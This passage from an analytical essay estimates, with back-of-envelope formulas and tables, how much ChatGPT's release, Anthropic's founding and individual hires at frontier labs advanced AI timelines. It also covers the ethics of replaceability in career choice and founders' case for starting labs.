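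The researcher at first found $10 billion far too high, because crediting every important event in AI with an effect that large would add up to much more than the total variation. But the researcher then pointed out that the variances of independent causes add up, whereas this objection had added their typical sizes. A hundred independent events that each move investment by $10 billion, up or down, produce a typical variation of only √100 × 10, or $100 billion. So $10 billion is a believable figure for the most successful AI product of its time, and the two sides came close to agreeing on it.

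They still disagreed about the number of weeks, and neither published a formula for converting money into time. The following reconstruction gets close to both answers. Suppose that AI reaches a given level when yearly investment reaches a given level, and that investment grows by a factor of g each year. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment by a fraction x, the field reaches every level early by:

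Time gained in years = ln(1 + x)/ln g

An extra $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of $200 billion to $500 billion. If investment doubles every year, the time gained is 1.5 to 3.7 weeks, which nearly matches the lower estimate.

The critic added that money attracted by ChatGPT would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI, and so counted each dollar three to five times. This turns 2 to 5 percent into 6 to 25 percent, and the time gained becomes 4.4 to 16.8 weeks. The multiplier explains most of the gap between the two sides, whose ranges have midpoints of 2.5 and 12 weeks. Multiplying 2.5 by four gives 10, which leaves only 2 of the 9.5 weeks' difference unexplained. The critic also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. An 8 percent chance of a six-month effect would account for the other 2 weeks.

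The multiplier is a guess based on the critic's rough impression that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to bring AGI closer as a dollar spent on AGI research. At that ratio, the multiplier is three to five if 11 to 26 percent of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research and all of the extra investment prompted by ChatGPT does. If only half of the extra investment goes there, the multiplier falls to between 1.7 and 2.8. Plenty of the money that followed ChatGPT went to companies that build applications on other firms' models, so the lower figures seem more realistic.

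### Checking the growth rate

The assumed growth rate matters as much as the multiplier. The table gives the time gained, in weeks, for both sides' percentages.

| Growth in investment per year | 2% extra | 5% extra | 6% extra | 25% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 28.7 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 16.8 |
| 4 times | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.1 |

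A given sum speeds up a fast-growing field less, because the field would soon have spent as much anyway. The researcher Carl Shulman reasons the same way in a comment quoted in Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023). If the effective computing power available for AI grows fourfold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources is only about two years behind them. Shulman was discussing how much time regulation could gain, but the same arithmetic applies to removing a firm.

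Evidence since 2022 favors the faster rates, at least for the leading labs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the amount companies were willing to spend on models was rising "something like 10X a year." Total investment in AI, including applications, has surely grown more slowly.

The critic's multiplier, which produces the higher estimate, assumes that only money spent on AGI matters. If so, the growth rate should also be that of the leading labs. With tenfold growth, the multiplier gives 1.3 to 5.1 weeks, close to the estimate the critic was arguing against. An estimator can use either a broad pool of money that grows slowly or a narrow one that grows fast, but should take both the extra percentage and the growth rate from the same pool.

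The formula also assumes that the extra percentage lasts. If total investment doubles every year, an extra $10 billion in 2023 has to grow to an extra $80 billion a year by 2026 to remain the same percentage. If ChatGPT instead caused a single burst of spending, its effect would fade quickly. Suppose AI's progress depends on all the money spent so far. By 2026 the field is spending eight times as much per year as in 2023, so a burst worth 2 to 5 percent of the 2023 total would put it only about one or two days ahead. The researcher likewise thought that a one-year rise would gain less than a week.

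Whether the extra money lasted depends on why people were so impressed. The researcher thought ChatGPT had closed a gap between what language models could do and what the public believed they could do, and that GPT-4 would have closed it anyway. On this view, most of the money would have arrived within months even without ChatGPT. The critic expected new companies and newly committed large ones to keep spending for years. Both can be partly right. A company that enters early may stay, while an investor who buys in early may have less to invest later.

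Money is also only one input to progress. If rising investment accounts for half of the field's progress, and the other half would have happened anyway, every figure in the table halves.

### The chatbots that rivals held back

Google and Anthropic both had working chatbots before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The difference ChatGPT made depends partly on how soon they would have released theirs without it.

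ChatGPT's success reportedly caused a "code red" at Google, which announced a test version of its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Google gave the public limited access to Bard in March, about four months after ChatGPT's release and more than a month after that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described an order to add generative AI within months to every Google service with more than a billion users. Google also reportedly planned more than 20 AI products that year.

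All this shows that Google hurried, but not by how much. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as later saying that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line." If this means three to six months after November 2022, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by about two months at most.

Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind, and some of his other remarks point to a longer wait. He said in the same talk that the product still had many problems and releasing it would have been risky. In The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, he describes the internal version as "a lot more toxic" and says it had not had enough training with human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate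 highly. Google had let the public try a limited version in 2022, and few people showed much interest. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) also attributes the delay to concerns about safety and reliability. A company with such high standards and a profitable search business to protect could easily have waited a year or more.

The researcher and the critic disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded. The researcher thought it was mainly because ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that training it on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as human feedback. If so, almost any lab with a good language model could have done the same. The critic thought human feedback had made ChatGPT a product a company could sell rather than one that would embarrass it. Pichai's account gives the critic some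 support, since Google had the model and the conversational format and still didn't consider the result fit to release. But Google also had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot than a startup did.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure about safety and didn't want to start a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had started one. So we can't infer from Claude's release date when Anthropic would have released it without ChatGPT. The company might have released it a few weeks later anyway, or waited until somebody else went first.

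Two rivals thus had the technology to build something like ChatGPT but little desire to release it first, much as DeepMind and Google could have built a model like GPT-3 before they saw a reason to. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back and changed nothing else, it would probably still have been the next company to impress the public, with GPT-4. It released that model on March 14, 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

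The estimate of three to seven years is for a much larger removal, in which OpenAI never scaled up its language models or trained them with human feedback. Its author called it eyeballing and asked for better figures. The estimate looks too long. GPT-3 probably came six months to a little over a year early because of OpenAI, and Google had a chatbot it could show the public by 2022. Even if Google had built that chatbot a year later and then hesitated for another year or two, a popular chatbot would have appeared one to three years late. Three years is possible, because without OpenAI there would also have been no Anthropic to worry Google. For a delay of seven years, Google, DeepMind and Meta would all have had to ignore a technology they were already using.

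### Whether an earlier product brings AGI forward equally

The estimate of 3 to 5 months for Anthropic comes from a reader's 2023 comment on Karnofsky's *Playbook*. The reader thought competition from Anthropic had probably led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Anthropic had also just enabled Claude to process much more text at once than rival models could, and the reader expected OpenAI to respond with something impressive.

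Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, doubted the size of the effect. His main objection was that releasing a product several months early doesn't necessarily make advanced AI arrive that much sooner. If ChatGPT had come out later, research and training would have continued. Labs like OpenAI and Google were already well funded and could work at close to full speed until GPT-4 came out, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned as much money. New investors and recruits would have arrived later, but Karnofsky expected them to contribute much less during those months than the existing labs.

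The reader replied that the effects compound. Early success brings in money and talent, which produce better AI, which attracts more money and speeds up AI research. A product released three months early should therefore bring advanced AI forward by at least three months, and probably more.

Compounding alone doesn't make the time shift grow. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year because each advance helps produce the next. A field that starts three months ahead is 19 percent more capable than it would have been. Ten years later the absolute gap is about a thousand times as large, but the field is still 19 percent more capable and three months ahead. A product release also brings forward only some of the inputs to AI progress, so the gain is less than three months if progress also has to wait for chips or scientific ideas.

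A lead can still grow if outside conditions get worse. A company that orders its chips just before a shortage may gain a year by being three months early, and a lab might finish a model just before a law would have stopped it. ChatGPT could also have changed the growth rate, for example by convincing governments to spend far more on AI than they otherwise would have, but GPT-4 or a later model would probably have convinced them too.

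Some of the disagreement is about what limits AI progress. If the price of computing power alone determines when a given level of AI arrives, releasing a chatbot early has no effect on that date. If progress requires a series of insights, each building on the one before, finding one a year early can bring everything after it forward by a year. In reality, progress depends on both computing power and insights. ChatGPT's release looks less important than OpenAI's earlier work in either case, because it involved few new insights and mostly showed people what OpenAI already had.

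Amodei's account of the industry gives Karnofsky's argument some support. He said in 2025 that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could produce frontier models, and he named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. All three were training large language models before ChatGPT came out. More than two years of excitement had produced many new AI companies but few at the frontier. ChatGPT may have affected the leading labs' pace more by bringing them money than by giving them new rivals.

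Attention from politicians works in the opposite direction. Karnofsky pointed out that anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI should subtract the effect of getting that regulation sooner from the acceleration. If ChatGPT caused rules that slow progress by 10 percent to arrive 15 weeks sooner, they would offset a week and a half of the acceleration. That would cancel a good part of the lower estimate for ChatGPT. But laws don't follow public interest this closely, and legislators might have passed the same rules on the same day without ChatGPT.

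### Hardware overhang

According to the hardware overhang argument, slowing AI now leads to a faster jump later. While AI developers spend little, chips keep getting better and cheaper, which creates an overhang of unused capacity. When developers become interested, they can scale up very quickly, and society has less time to see what is coming. OpenAI staff often made this argument in the company's early years as a reason not to worry about speeding up the field. It also implies that an early acceleration is partly offset by slower progress later.

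Two of Amodei's figures allow a rough calculation. Spending on models grows about tenfold a year, and the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold, so the effective size of the best models grows about 40-fold. Suppose that spending stalls for a year but costs keep falling on schedule. The field ends the year a factor of 10 behind where it would have been, and at a growth rate of 40-fold a year this is:

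ln 10/ln 40 = 0.62 years, or 7.5 months

A 12-month delay in spending therefore delays AI by only seven and a half months. The delay shrinks further if investors then increase spending faster to catch up. If spending grows 20-fold a year instead of tenfold, it catches up completely after 3.3 years. During those years the effective size of models grows 80-fold a year instead of 40-fold, which is the sudden jump described as a risk in the argument.

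The overhang would probably be smaller than this. Much of the fall in costs comes from the labs' own research, which would slow down if they had less money. Chipmakers also build factories in response to orders. If AI companies had ordered fewer chips in 2023, there would have been fewer to buy in 2025, and chipmakers could not have made up the shortfall at once. The argument for a large overhang was stronger around 2017, when AI companies used a small share of the world's advanced chips and could multiply their spending many times without running into a limit. Now that they buy most of what chipmakers can supply, a pause would leave much less unused hardware.

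### Anthropic's effect could have either sign

The reader's 3 to 5 months is an estimate of how much earlier OpenAI released its products. If a tenth to a third of this carried over to the whole field, Anthropic's existence had brought AI forward by one to seven weeks by mid-2023. The comment contained no direct evidence that OpenAI had hurried because of Anthropic, and OpenAI also had to worry about Google.

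Amodei has claimed that Anthropic had the opposite effect. He said in a podcast interview, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), that "probably the world gained a few months" because Anthropic decided not to release Claude in 2022. Six months before Claude's release in March 2023 is mid-September 2022, about 11 weeks before ChatGPT's release. So if Claude had started the race instead, the race would have begun up to 11 weeks earlier. Claude might also have attracted less attention than ChatGPT did, in which case the world gained less time.

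This gain doesn't offset the 3 to 5 months, because it comes from comparing the real Anthropic with a less cautious one. If nobody had founded Anthropic, there would have been no Claude to hold back, and the race would have started no earlier than it did. Anthropic's restraint is relevant to how the company should behave, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the company's existence.

The founders' alternative jobs reduce the estimate of Anthropic's effect. Amodei and the others left OpenAI at the end of 2020, after he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. Without Anthropic, many of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to another lab. OpenAI might then have finished GPT-4 sooner, though with less pressure to release it. In 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic was small and had no product, OpenAI could well have lost more progress from their departure than Anthropic added.

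*Anthropic AI made the right call* makes another argument for a negative effect. A single lab with clearly the best technology could charge high prices, and investors would pay a lot for a share of its profits. With several labs of similar quality, investors don't know who will win and expect competition to reduce everyone's profits, so each lab finds it harder to raise money. The argument resembles the finding that AMD slightly slowed Intel down by forcing it to charge less. But spending at the leading labs has grown about tenfold a year with at least three of them competing, so competition evidently hasn't deterred investors much. Also, without Anthropic, much of the money it raised would have gone somewhere other than OpenAI, and some might have stayed out of AI.

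Anthropic is now far larger, and the investment formula gives a first estimate of what would happen if it closed. Suppose that it has a quarter of the leading labs' resources and that its staff and money would replace half of its lost effort by moving elsewhere (a replacement fraction of one half). The field then loses an eighth of its resources. If those resources grow fourfold a year, the closure delays AI by about 5 weeks. The delay is 3 weeks at tenfold growth and 10 weeks at twofold growth. The same figures apply to OpenAI or any other lab of that size. These estimates leave out spillovers, and the one-quarter share is an illustration.

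Karnofsky's view changed along similar lines. He took the danger of acceleration more seriously in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, when one more ambitious lab might still have been what drew everyone's attention to AI. By 2025, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thought so many companies wanted to race that one firm's exit wouldn't matter much. A delay of 3 to 10 weeks is compatible with this view, though someone who expects those weeks to be very important might not consider the delay small.

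### A range for one scenario

The best evidence is for a narrow scenario in which OpenAI finishes the same models but doesn't release ChatGPT, and the public first sees such a chatbot when GPT-4 comes out on March 14, 2023. The milestone is the level the best AI models have reached by the end of 2026.

In this scenario, public excitement begins 15 weeks late. If all growth in spending had depended on it, while costs kept falling, the field would be 0.62 × 15, or about 9 weeks, behind. But the leading labs were already expanding. If a tenth of the growth depended on public excitement, the delay is about 1 week, and if half did, it is a little under 5 weeks. Using the leading labs' growth rate, the investment formula gives similar figures, from a little under half a week to 5 weeks.

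A reasonable range is therefore one to five weeks, with a best guess of about two weeks. The figure could be only a few days if investors later made up for the late start, or more than nine weeks if OpenAI, without ChatGPT's success, had also postponed GPT-4. Within the scenario as stated, the estimate depends most on how much of the growth in spending was a response to public excitement. ChatGPT's time shift would range from near zero, if Google and Microsoft would have spent just as much without that excitement, to near nine weeks, if they would have barely increased their spending.

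## Judging whether one more employee changes the pace

Closing a lab with a quarter of the leading labs' resources might delay AI by 3 to 10 weeks. Few people can make that decision, but thousands decide whether to take a job at such a lab. Some of them think AI is advancing too fast and take the job anyway, reasoning that someone else would if they didn't. This argument rests on two independent claims, an empirical one that AI would advance at about the same pace without them and a moral one that this makes it acceptable to join.

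### From chemical weapons to career advice

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who wishes nobody developed chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise do the same work. A hit man could use the same excuse, yet it is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

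Glover responded by pointing to consequences that the scientist had left out. Someone who turns the job down can look for a useful project that the other applicants wouldn't have chosen. Refusing on principle may slightly lower colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who instead takes the job and works as slowly as possible has to deceive people constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of life. Glover admitted that, despite these effects, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might have good reason to accept.

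Glover also distinguished making no difference from making a very small one. In one example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit leaves feeling innocent, but the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

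The same reasoning later became career advice. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) opens with the standard example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations that another surgeon would otherwise have performed. jefftk's *Replaceability* (2012) gives a longer version, in which a surgeon who operates until age 70 saves about 4,000 people. If she retires at 47 instead, the hospital replaces her, and other surgeons save the remaining 2,000.

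In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) used the idea to argue for earning money and giving it away. In his example, Sophie could save ten lives a week by working for a charity, but the next applicant would save nine, so she would save only one more by taking the job. If she instead takes a lucrative job and donates most of her pay, she displaces someone who would have donated very little. MacAskill extended the argument to some controversial jobs, such as engineering at a petrochemical company, where another engineer would do the work anyway, so Sophie would add no emissions and her donations would be a gain.

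### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In 2015, 80,000 Hours apologized for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, a claim it had used as a partial defense of harmful jobs. It worried that this advice had also put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. The surgeon example shows that the true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and a job that does half the harm it appears to do can still do great harm. One person's decision to take a job can matter because the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the first choice may be much better than the second, and the person who misses out can do useful work elsewhere.

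80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* shows how many corrections a proper estimate needs. Dividing medicine's total benefit by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives per career in Britain. Comparing countries suggests that one additional doctor saves only about seven, because Britain already has so many doctors. When a doctor leaves, colleagues take over the most important tasks and drop their own least important ones. Further corrections, including one for the fixed number of places at medical schools, bring the estimate down to one or two. Diminishing returns account for the largest reduction, and they would apply even if there were no rival applicant.

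Comparing only the first and second choices for a job also leaves out what the runner-up does next. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis. The runner-up takes another job and displaces a third person, who may displace a fourth.

Suppose four researchers compete for three jobs in a field, and would produce 1.5, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.8 units of work a year in any of them. If the best one stays out, the other three produce 3.4 units. If the best one joins, the weakest doesn't get a job and the total is 4.1. The field gains 0.7 units, seven times the gap between the best and second-best researchers.

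Employers also report that the first gap is substantial. In one survey of leaders in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, the median respondent said that hiring their first choice instead of their second was worth $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. People tend to answer such questions quickly and have reasons to exaggerate. 80,000 Hours says in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* that mistakes probably pushed up the answers to a similar survey.

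The same article explains how a small difference in output can become a large difference in net value. In its example, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Subtracting that cost leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate produces only 36 percent more than the second but adds five times as much net value.

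### Counting what a new worker displaces

A larger pool of applicants can also increase the number of jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, one more person entering a competitive labor market adds between zero and one job on average. The newcomer lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers go elsewhere. Write d for the number of extra workers employers would hire if wages fell by a dollar, and s for the number of workers who would leave:

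Extra jobs = d/(d + s)

If the two responses are equally strong, each newcomer adds half a job. The article suggests the number of jobs added is near zero where licenses limit the number of workers, below 0.5 in banking and consulting, and perhaps 0.5 to 1 in charities, whose staff strongly want to stay in the sector. It approaches 1 if an employer hires everyone above a certain standard and can't find enough of them. Frontier AI labs probably come close to this when hiring for rare research skills, but less so for ordinary software engineering.

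The field gains the new worker's output minus the output of whoever leaves because of the newcomer:

Gain to the field = worker's output − (1 − extra jobs) × output of a displaced worker

This compares joining the field with staying out of it. A researcher who would otherwise do the same work at a rival lab makes much less difference by changing employers.

To convert the gain into time, suppose that 10,000 people work on making frontier models more capable. If advancing a field by a year takes a year's work by everyone in it, as Ord's reasoning implies, an average worker advances it by 53 minutes a year. The table is based on the assumption that an average worker produces 1 unit and a displaced worker would have produced 0.8.

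| New worker | Output | Extra jobs | Gain to the field | Time shift per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average engineer, fixed number of jobs | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 11 minutes |
| Average engineer, some extra hiring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 32 minutes |
| Strong researcher, some extra hiring | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 58 minutes |
| Exceptional researcher, nobody displaced | 20 | 1 | 20 | 18 hours |

The number of workers and their outputs are illustrative. A twentyfold difference in output is plausible, since 80,000 Hours notes that some people who study productivity think researchers' output varies a hundredfold. But diminishing returns as strong as those in Gan's model would halve every time shift.

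So for most applicants, the empirical claim that AI would advance at the same pace without them is nearly right. But a thousand strong researchers would together bring AI forward by about 40 days for every year they worked, and each could truthfully say that their own share was less than an hour. The bandits reason the same way about their beans. If all thousand refused, the labs would have to go much further down their lists of applicants, so the average refusal would matter more than the table suggests.

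### An estimate for one small project

*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* estimates the harm from a single piece of work, an engineer's tool for automating part of coding. ("BOTEC" stands for back-of-the-envelope calculation.) The author assumed that the project would take 400 hours, or 0.2 working years, that it would speed up AI as much as a typical project of that size, and that faster progress raises the risk of human extinction. The estimated loss was 17 years of life across everyone now living, or about 370 hours for every hour of work. Divided among eight billion people, this is about a fifteenth of a second each.

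A reader of *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* objected that mainly the big labs advance the frontier, and that the average project elsewhere might even slow progress by distracting people with work that doesn't matter. The author agreed that, if so, the average project was a poor guide, and that an engineer who worked on a side project instead of joining a lab might be doing good. Another reader complained that the estimate left out the project's benefits. The author replied that no ordinary benefit was likely to be nearly as large as the harm.

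The answer depends heavily on beliefs about AI risk. Suppose the same 400 hours went into frontier work in a field of 10,000 people, and that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If people have 40 years left on average, the expected loss is about 64,000 years of life, nearly 4,000 times the published figure. The author also noted that speeding up AI may be good if nothing people do can make it safer, because any benefits would arrive sooner.

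### When chips are scarce and AI writes the code

A shortage of computing power reduces the effect of most new researchers, because they run experiments on chips that colleagues would have used. If 1 percent more staff speeds up research by only 0.2 percent, the strong researcher's time shift falls from 58 minutes a year to 12.

Chips also work like the manager's time in the hiring example. Suppose colleagues could have produced 0.9 units with the chips that a new researcher uses. A new researcher who produces 1 unit then adds 0.1, one who produces 1.5 adds 0.6, and one who produces 0.8 slows the lab down. So when chips are scarce, hiring the average applicant matters less and the gap between the first and second choices matters more.

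People who save computing power are especially valuable. If one researcher finds a way to train models with 1 percent less computing power, and the lab has a quarter of the field's chips, this is like giving the whole field about 0.25 percent more computing power. If 1 percent more computing power speeds up research by 0.8 percent, the field gains about 18 hours a year until someone else finds the same method.

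The shortage could get worse as AI improves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument for this. If one chip could run an AI software engineer as good as a human one, customers would pay far more to rent the chip, since human engineers are expensive.

The time shift from adding one employee depends on that person's share of the field's work. AI systems now write most of the code at leading labs. If writing code took 60 percent of an engineer's time and AI removes nine-tenths of that work, the engineer can get 2.2 times as much done. But colleagues and competitors have the same help, and one person's share doesn't change if everyone becomes 2.2 times as productive.

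One employee's share of the field's work falls if AI also does research without people. If AI does half of that work independently, each person's time shift halves. If AI still needs people to choose problems and check results, people who do this well become harder to replace, while those hired mainly to write code become easier to replace. Nobody has a reliable model of this yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mainly because it modeled AI's contribution to research differently.

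### Whether people worried about AI should join

Some opponents of the frontier labs advise every engineer who asks them against working at one. They argue that the labs mainly speed up progress toward AI that nobody can control, and that even safety research there usually helps the company sell its models or justify building stronger ones. Training with human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots commercially successful. These opponents also doubt that new employees can steer a lab against its financial interests or blow the whistle at the right moment. Junior staff may not see the most important information, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance.

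They respond to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway by granting that a worried engineer may be no better at it than whoever would be hired instead. But they wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on their being mediocre at their jobs. They also think such engineers could do more good in AI policy, so the comparison should include the policy work those engineers would give up.

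Defenders reply that a safety researcher's benefits could easily outweigh any acceleration. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers in the world, and 30 percent of a safety researcher's work at a lab also helps capabilities. A year's work then advances safety research by almost 9 hours and brings powerful AI forward by 16 minutes, leaving everyone else 16 minutes less for safety work. Displacement reduces both effects, so it hardly changes the comparison. By this measure, joining helps unless safety research at the lab is worth less than about 3 percent as much as average safety research.

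Some opponents think it is worth that little, because they believe the labs are only pretending to work on the problem. Defenders point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Neither the signatures nor the suspicion of bad faith is strong evidence about the quality of the research. The more serious objection is that safety staff give a lab credibility that helps it raise money and avoid regulation. The calculation omits this effect, which could be much larger than 16 minutes.

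The case for joining is much weaker for a capabilities researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast. The lab presumably chose that person because it expected them to make faster progress than the runner-up. Being more cautious than the runner-up helps only if that caution changes what the lab does.

### Taking part in a harm that would happen anyway

Many people think it is wrong to take part in a serious harm even if refusing would change nothing. 80,000 Hours gives the example that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man would have shot them a moment later. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could take a job making them and work with less enthusiasm than the next applicant. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse, because the job would violate his deepest commitments. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021)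 notes that Glover discussed this kind of objection as "the Solzhenitsyn principle," after the Soviet dissident who wrote that lies may come into the world, but not through him.

MacAskill replies that replaceability sometimes removes the objection. If Sophie takes the petrochemical job, nobody is worse off than if another engineer had taken it, and the people her donations help are better off. Everyone affected would therefore want her to take it if they understood the situation. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Few people think Schindler should have refused to take part.

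This reply doesn't apply well to capabilities research. Sophie can be an excellent engineer without adding to emissions, whereas a capabilities researcher's job is to make AI advance faster. If that is harmful, a better researcher does more harm than the runner-up would have done. Copying Schindler would mean doing the job badly on purpose, which would involve the constant deception Glover warned about.

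MacAskill also argues that a much greater good can justify a harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend. In wartime, for example, bombing an ammunition factory may kill some civilians but end the war early. A safety researcher could reasonably use this argument if the good is large and likely enough. The argument is less useful to someone whose main reason for joining is that the harm would happen anyway.

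People can also be inconsistent about credit and blame. According to a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog, someone who earns money in a harmful industry and donates it can feel wholly responsible for the good but feel that they share responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the industry. An AI researcher makes the same mistake by taking full credit for a safety improvement but no blame for a new capability, when a colleague would have found either one a month later.

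## Judging the case for founding or pausing a frontier lab

Founders of frontier labs have justified starting them by arguing that others would build the technology anyway. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI." Altman expected startup-like pay to attract many of the top 50 or so researchers, while a nonprofit structure would make the technology belong to the world. In a November email that OpenAI later published, he also planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

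Anthropic argues that if others are going to build powerful AI, careful developers should be among the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when many groups can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how they build it. A careful company could publish its safety methods, set an example and press for good laws. The founders believed this would make the overall risk from AI lower than if their company didn't exist.

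Both versions rest on three premises:

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. The new lab adds little speed.
3. The new lab's presence improves the outcome.

The first premise proves little on its own, because "anyway" can mean "eventually" or "at about the same time." Altman's email supports only "eventually," which, as with the microprocessor, could still mean a delay of a year or more. So the argument depends on how much the lab speeds up development and what the world gets in return.

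### Changing who wins without changing when

A new lab that takes most of its staff and money from rivals can change who wins the race without much changing when it ends. The table applies the race model to a lab that supplies a fifth of the field's total rate, when the expected wait for an advance is ten years.

| Share of the lab's effort that rivals would otherwise have had | Chance that the lab wins | How much earlier the advance comes |
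|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Half | 20% | 1.1 years |
| 90% | 20% | 2.4 months |
| All | 20% | No earlier |

The founders' argument is therefore strongest for a lab that hires people who would have done the same work at a less careful company. Altman's plan to recruit the top researchers partly fits this, since DeepMind, which Google owned, apparently wanted some of the same people. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman saying he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the company. His account is secondhand, but it suggests that many of the first staff could easily have worked for Google instead.

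But a bidding war also raises salaries, which draws more people into the field, and the table leaves out spillovers. GPT-3 alone probably came at least six months early because of OpenAI, so the second premise looks wrong for the company Altman was proposing.

The harm an acceleration does depends on what people would have done with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

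If Amodei is right, moving AI's timeline forward early on does much less harm than speeding up progress later. Suppose that models become worth studying two years before they become dangerous. If a lab brings both dates forward by six months, safety researchers still have two years. They have less than 22 months if the lab instead makes the whole field progress 10 percent faster during that period. Founders could admit that they sped up AI in its early years and still claim that this did little harm to safety research. The claim is less convincing for legislation and for theoretical research that didn't need strong models, since both lost the full six months.

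### Leading enough to set norms

Amodei calls the third premise in action a "race to the top," in which a lab's good practices pressure other companies to match them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

The second and third premises are therefore in tension. A small lab in a crowded field adds little speed, but its rivals can ignore it. A lab large enough to change how the industry behaves is probably also large enough to make rivals hurry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

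The best reply to the objection is that a lab can influence safety and pace through different activities. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. A lab could use this method, and publish its safety research, without being the first to release the strongest model. It would still need good enough models and enough money to attract recruits.

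Dates could show whether the two kinds of influence are separate. If rivals adopt safety practices soon after a lab publishes them, but bring their own products forward only after it releases a strong model, the lab could publish as before and release its models later. Evidence from times when the lab was behind is especially useful. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of Anthropic's models, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

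This is fairly good evidence that a lab can set a norm from second place. It doesn't show how much later the norm would have come without Anthropic, because a government or another lab might have written something similar within months. Founders who say that rivals would have developed the same capabilities without their lab also have to ask whether rivals would have done the same safety work.

### The safety community's part in creating the labs

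OpenAI and Anthropic both had close ties to the small community of researchers who worried early about AI risk. In a 2026 online discussion, several of its members argued about how much the community had sped up AI by helping to create these labs.

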